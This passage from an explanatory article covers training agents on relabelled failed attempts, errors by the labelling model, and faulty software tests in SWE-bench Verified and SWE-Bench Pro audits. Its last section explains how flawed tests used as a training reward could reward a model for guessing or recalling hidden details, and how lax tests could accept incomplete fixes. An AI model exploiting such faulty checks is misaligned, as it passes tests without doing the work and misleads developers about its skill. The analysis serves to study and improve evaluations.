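The robot chose its actions while pursuing the old instruction, so the update also needs a correction. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios from every step so far. On these long attempts, the median product was about 2 in a trillion, which makes the exact correction useless, so the method uses only the current step's ratio. This introduces some bias, but the median ratio was 0.94, so the typical correction was small.

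In simulation, the method matched the final performance of plain GRPO with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real arm that had to put a green container in a bowl, the success rate rose from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for GRPO. Before this training, the arm often grasped a roll of tape whatever the instruction. GRPO treated these attempts only as failures, while relabelling used them as practice at moving the tape.

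### When the labeller is wrong

A wrong label teaches the agent to do one thing when somebody asks for another. Li and colleagues checked 200 labels by hand and found 180 correct. One of the wrong labels was "put a cool tomato in fridge", but the agent had only cooled the tomato with the fridge and never put it inside. An agent that imitates this example learns to stop before the task is done.

An accuracy of 90 per cent is high considering that the same labelling model succeeded in only 21 per cent of tasks in unseen rooms when it acted as the agent. Recognising what happened seems much easier than making it happen. But average accuracy can be high even if every label for one kind of task is wrong. If that task made up 5 per cent of all labels, overall accuracy could still be 95 per cent, while the agent learned the task incorrectly.

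Correct labels can also be unrepresentative or incomplete. The agent often put objects down somewhere by accident but rarely examined one under a lamp, so examining tasks made up less than 5 per cent of the labels. With 800 demonstrations, the trained agent succeeded at examining tasks about 55 per cent of the time, its lowest rate for any kind of task. If an attempt to put a mug in the microwave also knocks a plate off the counter, the label "Put the mug in the microwave" is correct but leaves out the plate.

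Ding measured label quality with three human annotators and also varied the checks on the labels. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the web tasks, the results in per cent were:

| Training data | Invalid labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled failures, two models check the labels | 2.9 | 26.5 |
| Relabelled failures, one model | 5.9 | 25.7 |
| Relabelled failures, no confidence threshold | 15.0 | 22.3 |
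| Failures with randomly assigned requests | not measured | 20.4 |
| Successful attempts only | none relabelled | 17.8 |

Success falls as the share of invalid labels rises, but removing a check also changes how many examples the agent gets and which ones. Even attaching random requests to the examples led to a higher success rate than using successful attempts alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing more examples of how to use websites, regardless of the requests attached to them.

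The comparison between one checking model and two relies on a small sample. The annotators found 10 invalid labels among the 169 that the first model accepted and 4 among the 137 that both accepted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second check also rejects valid labels. The annotators judged about 39 per cent of the labels that the confidence filter rejected to be valid. The procedure also has a fallback that can keep a label the second model never approved. Some percentages reported for the second benchmark, ToolBench, don't correspond to a whole number of labels in the stated sample, so they are best treated as approximate.

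Ding also gives a simple bound on the harm. If a share p of the labels is correct, a correct label adds Δ to performance and a wrong one costs at most ε, the average gain is at least

p · Δ − (1 − p) · ε

With p = 0.971, this stays positive unless a wrong label does more than 33 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At the 90 per cent accuracy Li and colleagues found, the limit is 9 times. The bound applies to each label separately, so it doesn't cover errors that all reinforce the same wrong behaviour.

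The robot experiments tested the labels by their effect on learning. A policy trained on correctly matched labels closed a microwave 94 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts and changed nothing else, the success rate was 0. Random rewards also gave little benefit. Removing any one of the list of objects, the "Nothing" answer and the "unsure" answer slowed learning, presumably because more wrong labels got through. A labelling model with about an eighth as many parameters still gave most of the gain.

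Shuffled labels did much more harm here than random requests did in Ding's experiment. The robot policy started with no successes at the task, so at first it could learn only from the relabelled attempts, while Ding's agents also had 500 successful attempts to learn from.

All three methods keep some training signal that doesn't depend on the labeller. Li and colleagues give supplied demonstrations 70 per cent of the weight in training. Ding also trains on attempts that succeeded at their original task. The robot method keeps the original success reward and limits the influence of the relabelled part. Each method's final performance is also measured with a separate test, so a wrong label can slow learning or teach a bad habit, but it can't change what counts as success in that test.

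### A faulty success check in software

Automated software tests look like an unusually reliable goal predicate, because they either pass or fail and the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems, gives a language model a reported fault to fix in an open-source program, then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. These include regression tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards. They detect some of the damage a fix may do elsewhere, but only in functions that have tests.

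OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems, or 59.4 per cent:

- In 49 problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called get_annotation. A correct fix that used any other name failed.
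- In 26 problems, the tests covered extra features. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 problems had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 problems make up about 16 per cent of the full benchmark. These faults remained after an earlier review in which three experts examined each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with bad tests.

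The audit shows how a faulty predicate can reward something other than skill, although it examined an evaluation rather than a training run and so doesn't show an agent learning from such a predicate. In one problem, the tests required a new parameter, edit_only, that the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. If a developer used the same tests as a training reward, a correct fix without the parameter would receive no reward, while a model that supplied it from memory or by guessing would receive the full reward.

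Because of how its problems were chosen, the audit was also less likely to find tests that accept an incomplete fix. Such a test makes a problem easier, so a model would tend to pass it and the problem would be less likely to enter the sample. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found such tests in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Human reviewers identified them as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the 731 problems, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. Counting all kinds of fault, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the problems were broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after this audit.
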